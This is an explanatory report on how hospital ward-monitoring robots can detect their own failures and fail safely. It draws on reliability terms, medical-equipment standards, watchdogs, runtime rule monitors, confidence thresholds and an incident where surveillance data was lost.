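Stolte and colleagues' scheme omits fail-silent, a term that usually describes a component that produces no output after a failure. They leave it out partly because writers do not clearly distinguish it from fail-safe, and partly because silence usually carries information. If a system normally sends a continuous signal, the signal's absence indicates to the receiver that something is wrong.

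This makes a fail-silent component very different from a silent failure, despite the similar names. For example, the breathing sensor on the woman with a NEWS2 score of 7 counted 18 breaths instead of 22. A fail-silent sensor would have detected its own fault and sent nothing, leaving a gap in her chart. A gap is much better than a believable wrong number, as long as somebody sees it. The result is still a silent failure if the software fills the gap with the midnight value, or if nobody looks at the chart until morning.

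Fail-operational behaviour generally requires spare capacity. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. A motor that develops a fault switches itself off so that it doesn't work against the other. If the remaining motor can supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that force, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

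Two robots sharing a ward of 30 beds would work in much the same way. If each needs six minutes per patient, the pair is fail-operational, because one robot can visit all 30 patients in three hours and keep up the ward's four-hourly readings when the other breaks down. If each needs ten minutes, the remaining robot reaches only 24 patients in four hours, so the pair is not fail-operational and someone has to decide which six patients the nurses will measure.

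Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to keep the important ones running. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a car computer that shuts down non-critical programs and uses their resources to restart critical ones. This approach needs less duplicate hardware than full redundancy. A ward robot with a weak battery could stop making deliveries and greeting visitors, and use its remaining charge to monitor the patients with the highest scores.

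Degradation becomes risky when a partial result looks complete. Suppose the robot's blood pressure cuff fails but its other sensors still work. The woman's blood pressure contributed one of her 7 points. If the software treats the missing value as zero points, her score drops to 6, and she gets an urgent review instead of an emergency response. The robot should report that she has at least 6 points and that her blood pressure is missing. A nurse can then measure it and correct the score.

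How much of this a ward needs depends on how quickly a person can step in. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* argues that fail-safe and fail-silent designs are no longer sufficient for cars without a driver to fall back on. A hospital has staff to fall back on, but one or two nurses covering a whole ward at night are not standing by to take over. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, one sub-group of the workshop's participants lists the time a human has to take over among its criteria for comparing systems. For four-hourly vital signs, that time may be an hour or more, so a robot that stops and raises an alarm could be good enough, but the time is much shorter when someone has fallen and is bleeding.

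Stolte and colleagues also insist that each of these terms applies to a particular fault combination, not to a whole system. A robot may be fail-safe when its battery runs down and fail-unsafe when its breathing sensor drifts. Calling a robot "fail-safe" without listing the faults is therefore close to meaningless. Testing every combination isn't practical, because ten possible faults give 1,023 combinations of one or more. Engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which reduces the list to ten.

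### Single fault condition and essential performance

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, rests on a similar assumption. It requires equipment to remain free of unacceptable risk both in normal use and in a single fault condition, in which one safeguard is defective or one abnormal condition is present. For instance, if a robot's obstacle camera fails, a pressure-sensitive bumper might still stop the robot before it hurts someone.

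The standard also separates two kinds of safety that correspond roughly to the robot's two hazards. Basic safety concerns direct physical dangers, such as electric shock or crushing. Essential performance is the performance of a clinical function whose loss, or decline beyond the manufacturer's limits, would create an unacceptable risk. Manufacturers have to identify these functions by considering what would happen to patients without them. Counting breaths probably qualifies if nurses rely on the count, while welcoming visitors clearly does not.

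Setting the error limits takes clinical knowledge. Suppose a manufacturer allows the robot's measurement of a patient's breathing rate to be off by two breaths a minute. NEWS2 gives two points for 21 breaths and none for 20. A robot that counts 20 breaths for the woman who takes 22 is within the limit, but her score falls from 7 to 5. A limit of one breath would protect her, but not a patient who takes 21. No limit removes the problem entirely, so the manufacturer has to decide how often such errors may happen and whether to repeat borderline measurements.

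Manufacturers could also include the alarm in the definition, for example by requiring the robot to either deliver a reading within the limits or report within a minute that it cannot. A missing reading would then be acceptable if staff knew about it, while a false reading would count as a failure, which matches how the two affect patients.

The single-fault assumption works only if someone finds the first fault before a second occurs. A breathing sensor that has been wrong for three weeks still counts as one fault. If the pulse sensor then fails too, the robot has two faults, and the manufacturer may never have analysed that combination. Whether IEC 60601-1 applies to a given robot is a legal question that depends partly on whether the robot counts as medical equipment.

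### What IEEE 7009-2024 adds

IEEE 7009-2024 deals specifically with autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024), the engineering association that published the standard in July of that year, describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using effective fail-safe mechanisms. It is meant to help developers, users and regulators design such mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". Ken Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, calls it a requirement-based framework in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*.

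For a monitoring robot, working from requirements means replacing "the robot fails safely" with statements that a hospital can test. *Physical AI* offers a useful format, a hazard record that names who is affected, what triggers the hazard, which signals reveal it and how severe the result could be. For unwatched patients, the record might list the people in beds 9 to 20 as those affected, a stopped robot as the trigger, a missing heartbeat signal from the robot or an overdue reading as the signals, and a late response to someone who is getting worse as the result. This leads fairly directly to a testable requirement that when the heartbeat signal stops, an alarm must reach the nurse responsible for those beds within 30 seconds.

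*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was still being developed, lists environmental stress, a system's inadequate model of its environment, and worn components as possible causes of failure. All three are plausible on a ward. A robot may bump over door sills all day, treat a closed door as open, and run on a battery that holds less charge each month.

The draft of IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* included procedures for certifying a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong", according to an abstract on the European website StandICT. IEEE's description of the published version doesn't mention such a scale, so a hospital probably shouldn't expect suppliers to quote a score.

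Wallace also introduces a list of 505 publications that accompanies the standard. Of these, 365 are systematic reviews and similar syntheses, and 70 are empirical studies. Wallace warns that the listed publications did not necessarily influence the standard, so the size of the list is not evidence that the recommended methods work, least of all in hospitals.

A companion standard from the same group, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, will cover what to do when a system already in use starts to behave abnormally. IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and it is still in development. It may be more useful to wards than the first standard, because wards have to deal with robot faults that nobody foresaw.

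### How long a failure can go unnoticed

How long a failure goes unnoticed varies widely with the type of failure. In a hypothetical example, a robot measures the vital signs of 30 patients every four hours, or 180 readings a day (7.5 an hour). It sends a heartbeat signal every 10 seconds, and an alarm sounds when three in a row are missing. Staff check its sensors against a reference instrument once a week.

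| Failure | How staff find out | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | Three missing heartbeats | 25 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Robot stops, no heartbeat alarm | A patient's next reading is overdue | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Sensor reads wrongly | Weekly check | 84 hours | 168 hours |

The first row follows from the timing of the signals. If the robot stops just after sending a heartbeat, almost 30 seconds pass before the third one fails to arrive. If it stops just before the next heartbeat is due, the wait is 20 seconds. Staff then learn of the problem two hours before the average patient's next reading, which gives them time to organise a takeover without missing many readings.

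Without the alarm, a nurse who looks at one patient's chart will notice that the robot has stopped only when that patient's next reading is missing. The robot may have stopped at any moment in the four hours between readings, so the average delay is two hours. By then the last reading is four hours old. Staff could notice much sooner by following the list for the whole ward. If the readings are spread evenly, one is due every eight minutes, so the first gap appears on average about four minutes after the robot stops.

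Neither method helps when a sensor reads wrongly, because the heartbeat signals and the readings keep arriving. With weekly checks, such a fault lasts an average of 84 hours before the next check. In that time the robot records about 630 wrong readings, or 21 for each patient.

To find out how much of the time a robot spends in this condition, an engineer also needs to know how often the fault occurs. Let λ be the fault rate per hour and τ the number of hours between checks. If λτ is small, the probability of a fault between two checks is about λτ. A fault that does occur lasts τ/2 hours on average before the next check reveals it. The expected faulty time per interval is therefore λτ × τ/2. Dividing this by the length of the interval, τ, gives the fraction of time that the robot spends with an undetected fault:

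fraction ≈ λτ/2

With a fault rate of 0.001 per hour (about one fault every six weeks of operation) and a check every 168 hours, the fraction is 0.001 × 168 ÷ 2 = 0.084, or 8.4%. The robot takes 1,260 readings a week, so about 106 of them are wrong on average. These errors are clustered, because the sensor works throughout in roughly 85 weeks out of 100 and is wrong for days at a stretch in the others.

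If the robot also tests itself continuously and catches 90% of faults as soon as they occur, only the remaining 10% wait for the weekly check. The effective fault rate falls to 0.0001 per hour and the fraction to 0.84%, or about 11 wrong readings a week. A daily check without self-tests would bring the fraction down to 1.2%, so a hospital whose supplier can't offer good self-tests could get most of the benefit with a few minutes' work a day.

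### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that λτ is small. The exact expression, for a constant fault rate, is

fraction = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ (λτ)

which gives 7.9% instead of 8.4% for the weekly check. The approximation errs on the cautious side, and the difference hardly matters here. It grows when faults are frequent or checks are rare.

Faults probably do not occur at a constant rate. Worn parts fail more often as they age, and a software update can introduce a fault on every robot at once. Some faults also come and go, as TIAGo's camera problem did, so a check at another moment might have missed it.

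The formula also assumes that the weekly check finds every fault and that staff take the robot out of use immediately. Suppose the check misses one fault in ten because staff test the breathing sensor on a healthy colleague who sits upright without a blanket. The missed faults remain until the yearly service. They occur at a rate of only 0.0001 per hour, but with 8,760 hours between services, the exact expression gives an average of 33% of the year with such a fault, so the quality of the check can matter more than its frequency.

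The estimate may be too pessimistic in assuming that every fault goes undetected until the check, since a nurse will question a temperature of 25 °C straight away. The calculation fits faults that produce believable values, such as a reading of 18 breaths per minute instead of 22.

Backup equipment adds another assumption, that the robot and its backup fail independently. Suppose a second sensor has the same fault rate and weekly check as the first. If the two fail independently, both are wrong at once a little under 1% of the time. If one fault in ten affects both, that time nearly doubles. Self-tests that catch 90% of all faults on both sensors reduce the time sharply, but they also raise the proportion caused by shared faults. Shared faults then account for about ten times as much of the remaining time as separate faults that happen to coincide.

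Shared faults have ordinary causes. Both devices may use the same wireless network or the same outdated list of which patient is in which bed, or a technician may have adjusted both against the same faulty reference. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot for inspecting nuclear plants whose safety system must be physically separate from its controls to avoid shared faults. The nearest equivalent on a ward is a nurse who counts the patient's breaths with a watch. Her count has almost no sources of error in common with the robot's sensor, unless she has already seen the 18 on the screen and stops counting at that number.

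## How can a robot tell that it has failed?

The last example assumed that self-tests catch 90% of sensor faults. The faults a real robot catches depend on the checks it runs. Some checks only confirm that a program is still running, while others can detect a wrong answer from a program that seems to work. Most of the evidence comes from a race car, laboratory tests and simulations, and little comes from hospital wards. The two designs written for hospitals are untested.

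### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a countdown that restarts a computer, or puts it into a safe state, when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the countdown, but if the software hangs, the countdown runs out. The timer often sits on a separate chip, so it still works if the main processor fails.

How well a watchdog works depends heavily on which program resets its countdown. *Top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010), a post on an embedded software blog, warns against resetting it from a second timer, for example one that fires every 200 milliseconds when the watchdog allows 250. The second timer can keep firing after the main program has hung, so the watchdog never runs out. *Proper watchdog timer use* (2014), on the same blog, adds that every task has to contribute to the reset. Otherwise a patrol robot's driving software could keep resetting the watchdog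 after its fall detection had crashed, and the robot would continue its rounds without checking for falls. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, a basic watchdog detects only a complete hang and does not check whether individual tasks run on time.

Giving each important program its own heartbeat solves part of this problem. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes such a system on a driverless race car. A monitor stops the car if any program's heartbeat is overdue. If the heartbeats are numbered, the monitor can also count how many went missing.

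How the car stops depends on what has failed. If the steering program crashes, the monitor requests a gradual stop. If the speed control has crashed too, the monitor sends a brake command itself. If the link to the brakes has failed, someone has to shut off the engine by radio. A ward robot needs a similar last resort. If its alert software has crashed, a receiver at the nurses' station has to sound the alarm instead.

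Harder and colleagues also show how to choose the time limits. The car may go 10 seconds without a signal from its base station, because parts of the track have poor radio coverage. It may go only half a second without a satellite position, because at 40 metres per second it covers 20 metres in that time, the furthest the team would let it drive on an estimated position. A hospital could set its own limits from how long the robot takes to cross a wireless dead spot and how far it can safely drive without a position reading.

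Heartbeats catch programs that crash or freeze, but not a sensor that keeps sending wrong values.

### Checking the data

The next step is to check the data itself. On the race car, software rejects values outside a set range and monitors how often new values arrive. It also stops the car if the satellite receiver estimates its own error at more than 35 centimetres. For sensors that give no such estimate, Harder and colleagues suggest checking for unexpected jumps from earlier values. For a finger sensor, the equivalent is to check signal quality. If the pulse signal is weak or irregular because the patient is moving, the robot shouldn't use the oxygen value calculated from that signal.

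Data can also be correct but old. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024), a study of setup errors in a common robot software platform, describes unsafe behaviour when messages arrive too rarely to reflect the robot's surroundings. Checking the arrival rate helps, but a program that resends the same old reading every second would pass that check. The robot also has to check when the sensor took the measurement.

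Whether missing data indicates a failure depends on what the robot is doing. *A generic approach for reactive stateful mitigation of application failures* (2024) gives the example of a robot that stands still to handle an object. Its wheels normally receive no commands during this task, but its arm joints should be sending data. Similarly, a breathing sensor has nothing to measure in the corridor but should produce a signal at the bedside. A check that ignores the task will either raise false alarms in corridors or miss a lost signal at the bedside.

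These checks catch a loose probe, a frozen camera image or a pulse of 400. They miss any wrong value that looks normal, but tighter limits could make the robot discard a real pulse of 190 from the sickest patient on the ward. The robot should repeat a measurement that seems implausible and report both values. It also shouldn't reject data without reporting it. The sample code in *HALO* ignores an out-of-range value, which is acceptable on a car where another check stops the vehicle if good data doesn't arrive. Without that second check, ignoring bad readings would hide the failure.

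### Checking the patient

A robot that checks only the bed number will not notice that two patients have swapped beds. To catch a swap, it has to identify the person by a wristband code or face recognition. A blanket can cover the wristband and an oxygen mask can cover the face, so using both methods is safer than using only one.

Comparing a new reading with earlier ones is a poor way to confirm a patient's identity. If two patients in neighbouring beds both have ordinary blood pressure, their readings can be swapped without a visible jump in either record, and a large jump may mean that the right patient has become ill. When Florence failed to detect a face in Singapore, the patient had to wait. A wrong match would have been worse, because the robot would have carried on as normal. If the robot can't confirm who is in the bed, it should store the reading as unassigned and ask a nurse, even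 if the bed number suggests a likely name.

### Comparing two sensors

A second sensor can reveal a plausible but wrong reading that the first can't detect on its own. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which. With three sensors, two can outvote a faulty third. Harder and colleagues ruled out voting because their car had too few sensors and the race rules forbade adding more. A ward robot will often have too few sensors as well, so a nurse will have to take the third measurement.

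In *A ROS-Based Multi-Modal Architecture for Fall Detection and Response*, Zoughalian, Tarakli and colleagues (2026) tested two different kinds of sensor. A smartwatch detected a possible fall from sudden movement followed by stillness. A robot then searched for the person, used its camera to check whether they had fallen, and asked whether they were all right. In a laboratory arranged like a flat, eight adults aged 24 to 31 each fell onto a mat twice, knelt once and lay down on a couch once. The robot took an average of 43.5 seconds to find and assess the person.

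The watch had a recall of 0.938 and a precision of 0.833, and the camera had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.882. With 16 falls in 32 trials, these figures are consistent with the watch catching 15 falls and raising three false alarms, and the camera confirming all 15 falls and rejecting one of the false alarms. The robot set off only when the watch raised an alarm, so the camera could correct false alarms but could not detect a fall the watch had missed. The camera's perfect recall therefore excludes the sixteenth fall.

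The camera could also cancel a true alarm, because the robot spoke to the person only if both sensors indicated a fall. On a separate set of test images, the camera software found 75% of falls. If it did no better on a ward, and its errors were unrelated to the watch's, the pair would detect about 71% of falls (0.938 × 0.753). A system that raised the alarm when either sensor detected a fall would miss fewer than 2%, provided the camera was already in the room, but it would raise more false alarms. The designer has to decide whether reducing missed falls or false alarms matters more.

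### Checking behaviour against rules

A robot can behave wrongly even when all its parts work. Harder and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of fault, in which fault-free data leads to an unsafe decision, and judged it the most frequent kind on their car. Detecting it requires a runtime monitor with rules about what the robot should do.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, built a monitor for ROS 2, the current version of the robot software platform ROS. ROS 2 handles long jobs, such as driving to a bed, as "actions". One program requests the action, and another accepts or refuses it, reports progress and returns a result. The monitor sits between them and checks each message against the rules. It can refuse a request before the job begins, but once the robot has accepted the job, the monitor has to cancel it. If the monitor only blocked the progress messages,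 the robot would keep driving and the requesting program would stop receiving updates.

In a simulation, the monitor let a robot drive only when its arm was in a safe position and blocked new arm movements while it was driving. A ward could use a similar rule to stop a robot from leaving while its blood pressure cuff is around a patient's arm. Each message has to wait until the monitor has checked it, which slows the robot down. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions, but they did not measure delays when several actions ran at once.

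A runtime monitor catches only violations that someone has written a rule for, and it depends on the messages it receives being accurate. If the cuff's sensor wrongly reports that the cuff is off, the monitor lets the robot drive away.

### A care plan as a set of timed rules

For a monitoring robot, the most useful rules concern the patient's care. Hospitals already write down many of these rules in clinical pathways, which are plans that set out when to give medicines, when to take measurements and what values to expect. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such a plan into rules that a robot checks as care proceeds. The design dates from July 2026, and nobody has deployed it.

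In the design, the patient wears a blood pressure cuff and other sensors and takes medicine from a smart pill dispenser. When a step is due, a robot such as TIAGo Pro, a model related to the one in Badalona, drives to the bed. It uses its camera to check that the patient is there and starts the measurement. The runtime monitor runs on the robot, so alerts do not have to go through the cloud.

Before the session starts, software converts the clinician's plan into four kinds of rules, which the robot cannot change. The rules cover the permitted range of a measurement, its timing, the order of clinical steps and links between devices, such as a fall in blood pressure after the dispenser opens. This keeps clinicians in charge, but a prescription changed at noon has to reach the robot before the evening dose, or the robot will check that dose against the old plan.

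The rules use Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for stating what a changing measurement must do and by when. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) introduce such languages in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* with the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen every hour and the other rooms every two hours. The hospital design relies mostly on two expressions. "Always" means that a condition must hold at every check, such as a systolic blood pressure between 110 and 140. "Eventually, within a window" means that a condition must hold at least once between two times, such as a fall in blood pressure one to three hours after a pill.

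The language also provides a score, called robustness, for how well a measurement meets a rule or how badly it breaks it. For the blood pressure range, the score is the distance to the nearer limit:

score = min(BP − 110, 140 − BP)

A reading of 125 scores 15, the highest possible score. A reading of 152 scores min(42, −12) = −12, because it is 12 above the upper limit. An "always" rule takes the worst score over the whole period, so one bad reading violates it. An "eventually" rule takes the best score in the window, so one good reading satisfies it.

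### How sure is the system?

A blood pressure 12 points over the limit matters less if the measurement is doubtful. Franchini and colleagues therefore keep the confidence of each alert separate from its severity. A single "abnormality score" could be the same for a slight but certain problem and a serious but doubtful one, although a nurse would handle them differently.

The confidence comes partly from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around its new predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the steps. For example, a hospital could compare 99 of a model's blood pressure predictions with the cuff readings that followed, then sort the errors by size. For a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, it would use the 90th smallest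 error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 9 points, a new prediction of 135 becomes a range of 126 to 144.

The method works with any model, although a poor model gives ranges too wide to be useful. But the 90% is an average over all cases. If the range contains the true value 95% of the time for the nine patients in ten who are stable, and only 45% of the time for the tenth, the overall figure is still 90%. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the cases the errors came from. Franchini and colleagues acknowledge that vital signs often break this condition around clinical events, which is when staff most need the estimate.

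The design flags a violation only when the range "exits" the safe region, but the paper does not specify whether all of the range must be outside or only part. With a margin of 9 points either side of the prediction, the alert would start at a prediction of 150 if all of the range must be outside, and at 132 if only part must be. Predictions can only prompt early warnings between measurements, and the final verdict is based on measured values.

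### One invented day

Franchini and colleagues illustrate the design with a made-up day for a patient with high blood pressure. The plan prescribes two pills, at 07:00 and 21:00, and five blood pressure measurements. The monitor classifies each violation as a change in the patient, an equipment failure or tampering.

| Time | Event | Severity | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Dispenser opens for scheduled pill | +18 | 0.97 | No violation |
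| 08:55 | Blood pressure of 152 | −12 | 0.94 | Change in the patient |
| 15:00 | Blood pressure measurement cut short at 9 seconds | −21 | 0.71 | Equipment failure |
| 21:00 | Dispenser opens for scheduled pill | +15 | 0.96 | No violation |
| 21:02 | Dispenser opens again | −8 | 0.42 | Tampering |

The 08:55 reading is the clearest case. It is over the limit, and the prediction model, the rules and the confidence estimate all agree. It is also within the 08:00 to 10:00 window for the morning pill. That reading alone doesn't show that the pill has failed, because the pressure may have been higher before the dose and still has an hour to fall.

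At 15:00, the measurement stopped early and the cuff's software switched to "inactive" at the same moment, so the monitor attributes the failure to the cuff rather than the patient. A faulty sensor can still be mistaken for a clinical event, although Franchini and colleagues conclude that it cannot. A cuff that reads 12 points too high stays active throughout and would produce the same alert as the one at 08:55. The monitor can also mistake a problem with the patient for a cuff fault, because a confused patient who pulls off the cuff also cuts the measurement short. Whatever the cause, nobody knows the patient's blood pressure at 15:00, so someone still has to measure it.

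The paper attributes the 21:02 alert to two broken rules, one against taking too many doses and one requiring blood pressure to fall as expected after a pill. Only the first can justify an alert at that time, because the dispenser has already opened three times on a day with two prescribed doses, and no later event can change that. The drug's effect is due between 22:02 and 00:02, so its absence at 21:02 does not show that the second rule has been broken.

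Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *MSTLO*, a software library for checking such rules. The library can reject an "always" rule at the first violation, but it can reject an "eventually" rule only once the rule's window closes without a reading that meets it. Franchini and colleagues also mention this delay when they describe their rules, but they overlook it in their account of the 21:02 alert.

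Even waiting until midnight may not settle the matter. The scheduled 21:00 pill should take effect between 22:00 and 00:00, almost the same two hours as the first pill. If the patient swallowed the first pill and hid the second, one fall in blood pressure would satisfy the rule for both. The robot would also need to measure blood pressure during the window, and the example does not give the times of the remaining measurements.

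The severity scores also need work. Franchini and colleagues want to rank alerts by them, but 12 points of blood pressure and one extra pill are in different units. They also don't explain why a third dose, which exceeds the limit by one, scores −8. The scores in the table rank a failed measurement first and a possible double dose of blood pressure medicine last. Clinicians would have to set a scale for each rule before a ward could use such a ranking.

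### Detecting tampering

Someone could tamper with the system by sending the robot false data, fooling its camera into detecting a patient who isn't there, or opening the dispenser to make it look as if the patient has taken a pill. Franchini and colleagues rely on contradictions between devices to detect tampering. For example, if a sensor supposedly worn by the patient reports steady readings from an empty bed, the robot's camera can show that the bed is empty. A static sensor network without a camera would lack that check.

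The method misses false data that agrees with everything else. If someone replays yesterday's normal readings while the patient is in bed, the readings break no rule. The camera checks that a patient is present but doesn't identify them. If a patient puts his cuff on a visitor's arm, the robot finds him in bed, receives the visitor's normal blood pressure and moves on.

The robot also cannot infer intent from a broken rule. A patient may have opened the dispenser at 21:02 because they forgot taking a pill two minutes earlier, or a nurse may have been refilling it. Labelling the event as tampering could send the alert to the wrong person. If the patient may have taken a double dose, a nurse should check the patient and their blood pressure before asking who opened the dispenser. The design has the robot alert a clinician and lock the dispenser. Locking it prevents a fourth opening but could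 also block the next morning's dose if nobody unlocks it.

Staff could misread the confidence of 0.42, which reflects doubt about why the third opening happened. The count of three openings is fairly certain, but a busy nurse may read the low number as "probably nothing". Franchini and colleagues call for studies of how staff interpret an alert with high severity but low confidence, or the reverse.

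### Confidence thresholds and hard stops

*Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* (Kim, October 2026) proposes a framework for training nursing robots in simulated wards under nurses' guidance. In the framework's safety layer, the robot continuously estimates its confidence in what it perceives and does, and acts on those estimates. It calculates them with either conformal prediction or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

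Three conditions trigger a hard stop: too much force, confidence below a threshold for the task, or a situation unlike anything in the robot's training. When uncertain, the robot should "stop and escalate". A nurse can override the robot at any time, and it should respond in less than 500 milliseconds. The system logs all decisions, confidence scores and overrides for later review.

The framework is conceptual, and Kim leaves the thresholds to future trials, but does set a target for the override. The robot should respond within half a second of the nurse's command. At one metre per second, it could travel up to half a metre in that time before it begins to brake, so it may need to drive more slowly near beds. The target also excludes the time the nurse needs to notice the problem. Kim suggests building the override in ROS 2, but it would then depend on some of the software it is supposed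 to control. The robot would still need a separate emergency stop button that works when that software has hung.

A confidence threshold catches blurred images and unfamiliar situations, but a robot can also be confident and wrong. For example, a blanket can make the breath count too low, and if the signal is otherwise clean, the robot cannot detect the error from the signal alone.

### A failure predictor outside the simulator

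Confidence estimates that work in simulation may not work on real equipment. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (October 2026), Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues trained a robot to steer a catheter and wire through the veins of the brain. A separate program estimated the probability that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps. It displayed a warning when the estimate reached 50%. If the estimate stayed above 80% for six steps in a row, the program could pull the wire back automatically.

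In 1,000 simulated attempts, the predictor warned of 99.3% to 100% of failures, depending on the task and the anatomy, typically about three seconds ahead. It raised false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful attempts. The team then made 20 attempts with a real robot in 3D-printed veins, and 14 succeeded. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it also rose during successful attempts. On the harder of the two routes, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later part of successful attempts, so the warning would often have been on while the robot was doing well.

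Robertshaw and colleagues suspect the real robot's movements, timing or camera coordinates differed from the simulation's. Successful attempts took 10 to 13 seconds on average in simulation but 85 to 188 seconds with the real robot. They did not compare attempts with and without the automatic withdrawal, so nobody knows whether it helped.

Twenty attempts are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, and a catheter in a plastic vein is very different from a robot on a ward. Still, a patrol robot trained on simulated falls could have the same problem. Real corridors would differ from the simulated ones, and the robot's confidence scores could shift even if it still detected falls well. A hospital should therefore ask for false-alarm figures from a real ward, preferably its own.

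### The cost of stopping when in doubt

The amount of work that unnecessary stops create depends on what the robot does after a doubtful reading. Suppose a robot measures 30 patients per round and 5% of its readings fall below its confidence threshold. If every doubtful reading stops the round, the robot will complete only about one round in five without interruption, because 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21. If it skips the reading, alerts a nurse and continues, the nurse has to measure one or two patients per round on average.

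The robot should therefore stop at once if it may be about to hit someone, but if it is unsure of a breathing rate, it can measure again, report any missing reading and continue. If doubtful readings were independent, three particular patients in a row would all give one only about once in 8,000 times, so a run of three probably means that the sensor is faulty and the robot should hand over the rest of the round.

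The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the robot is failing, *H* the harm of continuing if it is, and *S* the cost of stopping if it isn't. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, which means when

*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *H*)

If continuing with a fault is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop once the probability of failure exceeds about 5%. On a night when the only nurse is with an emergency, an unnecessary stop may be four times as bad, which would raise the threshold to about 17%. These thresholds work only if the robot's estimates of the probability of failure are realistic. With the catheter robot's estimates, either threshold would have interrupted many successful attempts.

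Kim leaves open how to balance safety against the disruption from too many escalations. Part of that disruption is alarm fatigue, and part falls on particular patients. A robot that skips doubtful readings would repeatedly skip patients who can't reach its sensor, as some in Florence's trial couldn't. A ward could detect this by counting skipped readings per patient as well as per shift. If the same three patients account for most of them, a nurse can permanently take over their readings and leave the other patients to the robot.

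## What should staff do when a robot stops monitoring?

On 18 January 2026, the central surveillance system in a heart intensive care unit lost its connection to the server twice, at around 11:00 and 13:00. Each time, the system gave staff no live data and recorded nothing. Nobody noticed until 16:00, when staff tried to look at the recordings. A staff member with extra training followed the restart instructions, but the command had no effect and the screen then froze. The IT department finally restarted the main computer.

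*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes the incident from a single report in a national database. It does not name the hospital or the country, and the date may not be exact because Jabin mentions removing dates to protect confidentiality.

The investigation found two weaknesses that made the lost connection worse. The system gave no alert when the connection dropped, and the restart procedure did not work once the system had stopped responding. The investigation found no confirmed harm to patients, but this is weak reassurance because the missing recordings might have shown an undetected heart rhythm problem.

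The hospital restarted the system and reviewed its recovery procedures. The other measures were still plans or recommendations: automatic alerts, tested restart instructions, closer cooperation between ward and IT staff, and possibly a backup system. Jabin analysed the incident with five established frameworks for classifying safety problems and found no mistake by ward staff with any of them. Jabin treats this agreement as a sign of a robust result, but the five analyses don't independently confirm each other because the same author based them all on the same short account.

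### From a heart unit to a ward robot

Staff in the heart unit learned of the first loss five hours late, when they looked for old data. The incident involved no robot, but a ward could discover a stopped robot in the same way if it has no alarm that sounds when the robot's regular status signal stops.

Jabin recommends that alerts reach the ward and the IT department at the same time and be easy for staff to tell apart from patient alarms. The paper also recommends a visible indicator of whether the system is storing data. For a robot, this indicator belongs at the nurses' station, because a robot with a flat battery in a side corridor looks much like one waiting for its next round.

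Jabin suggests that a restart command should produce a confirmation or an error message, and that the instructions should state when to stop trying and call IT. On a ward with a robot, it also makes sense to separate repairing the robot from caring for patients, because a nurse isn't measuring anyone's blood pressure while spending 20 minutes restarting a robot.

Data loss is easier to prevent. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a hospital system in which bedside monitors store their data when the server connection fails and send it once the connection returns. The system loses data only when a patient is on a wireless transport monitor that is out of range. A robot could also store readings while disconnected, but those readings can't alert anyone until the robot sends them.

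Intensive care units and general wards differ most in how much time staff have to respond when a robot stops monitoring. In intensive care, a dangerous heart rhythm can kill within minutes, and no later measurement can show what happened during an unwatched hour. On a general ward that measures vital signs every four hours, nurses who learn of the failure within a minute can still take the next reading on time. But a general ward at night has far fewer nurses per patient to do this work than an intensive care unit has.

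### Silencing an alarm and taking over

An alarm would have helped the heart unit, but alarms only help patients if somebody acts on them. An amendment to IEC 60601-1-8, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for alarms in medical electrical equipment, describes alarm systems spread over several devices (IEC, 2020). One part detects the problem, another decides whom to notify, and a third sounds the alarm. For a broken robot, these could be the receiver that listens for its heartbeats, a hospital server and a nurse's phone.

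The standard distinguishes three types of system:

| Type | Does it guarantee delivery? | Can the nurse respond through it? | Possible ward example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed information system | No | Not necessarily | One-way pager |
| Distributed alarm system | Yes, or it raises a technical alarm | Not necessarily | Alarm panel at the nurses' station |
| Distributed alarm system with operator confirmation | Yes, or it raises a technical alarm | Yes | Phone with "accept" and "reject" buttons |

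If communication fails in either of the two alarm systems, that system must raise a technical alarm on all the devices concerned. A device that only provides information and can't do this must carry a warning that staff should not rely on it for alarms. A robot that reports its faults through an ordinary messaging app would probably belong in this category, so the ward should have another way of learning that the robot has stopped.

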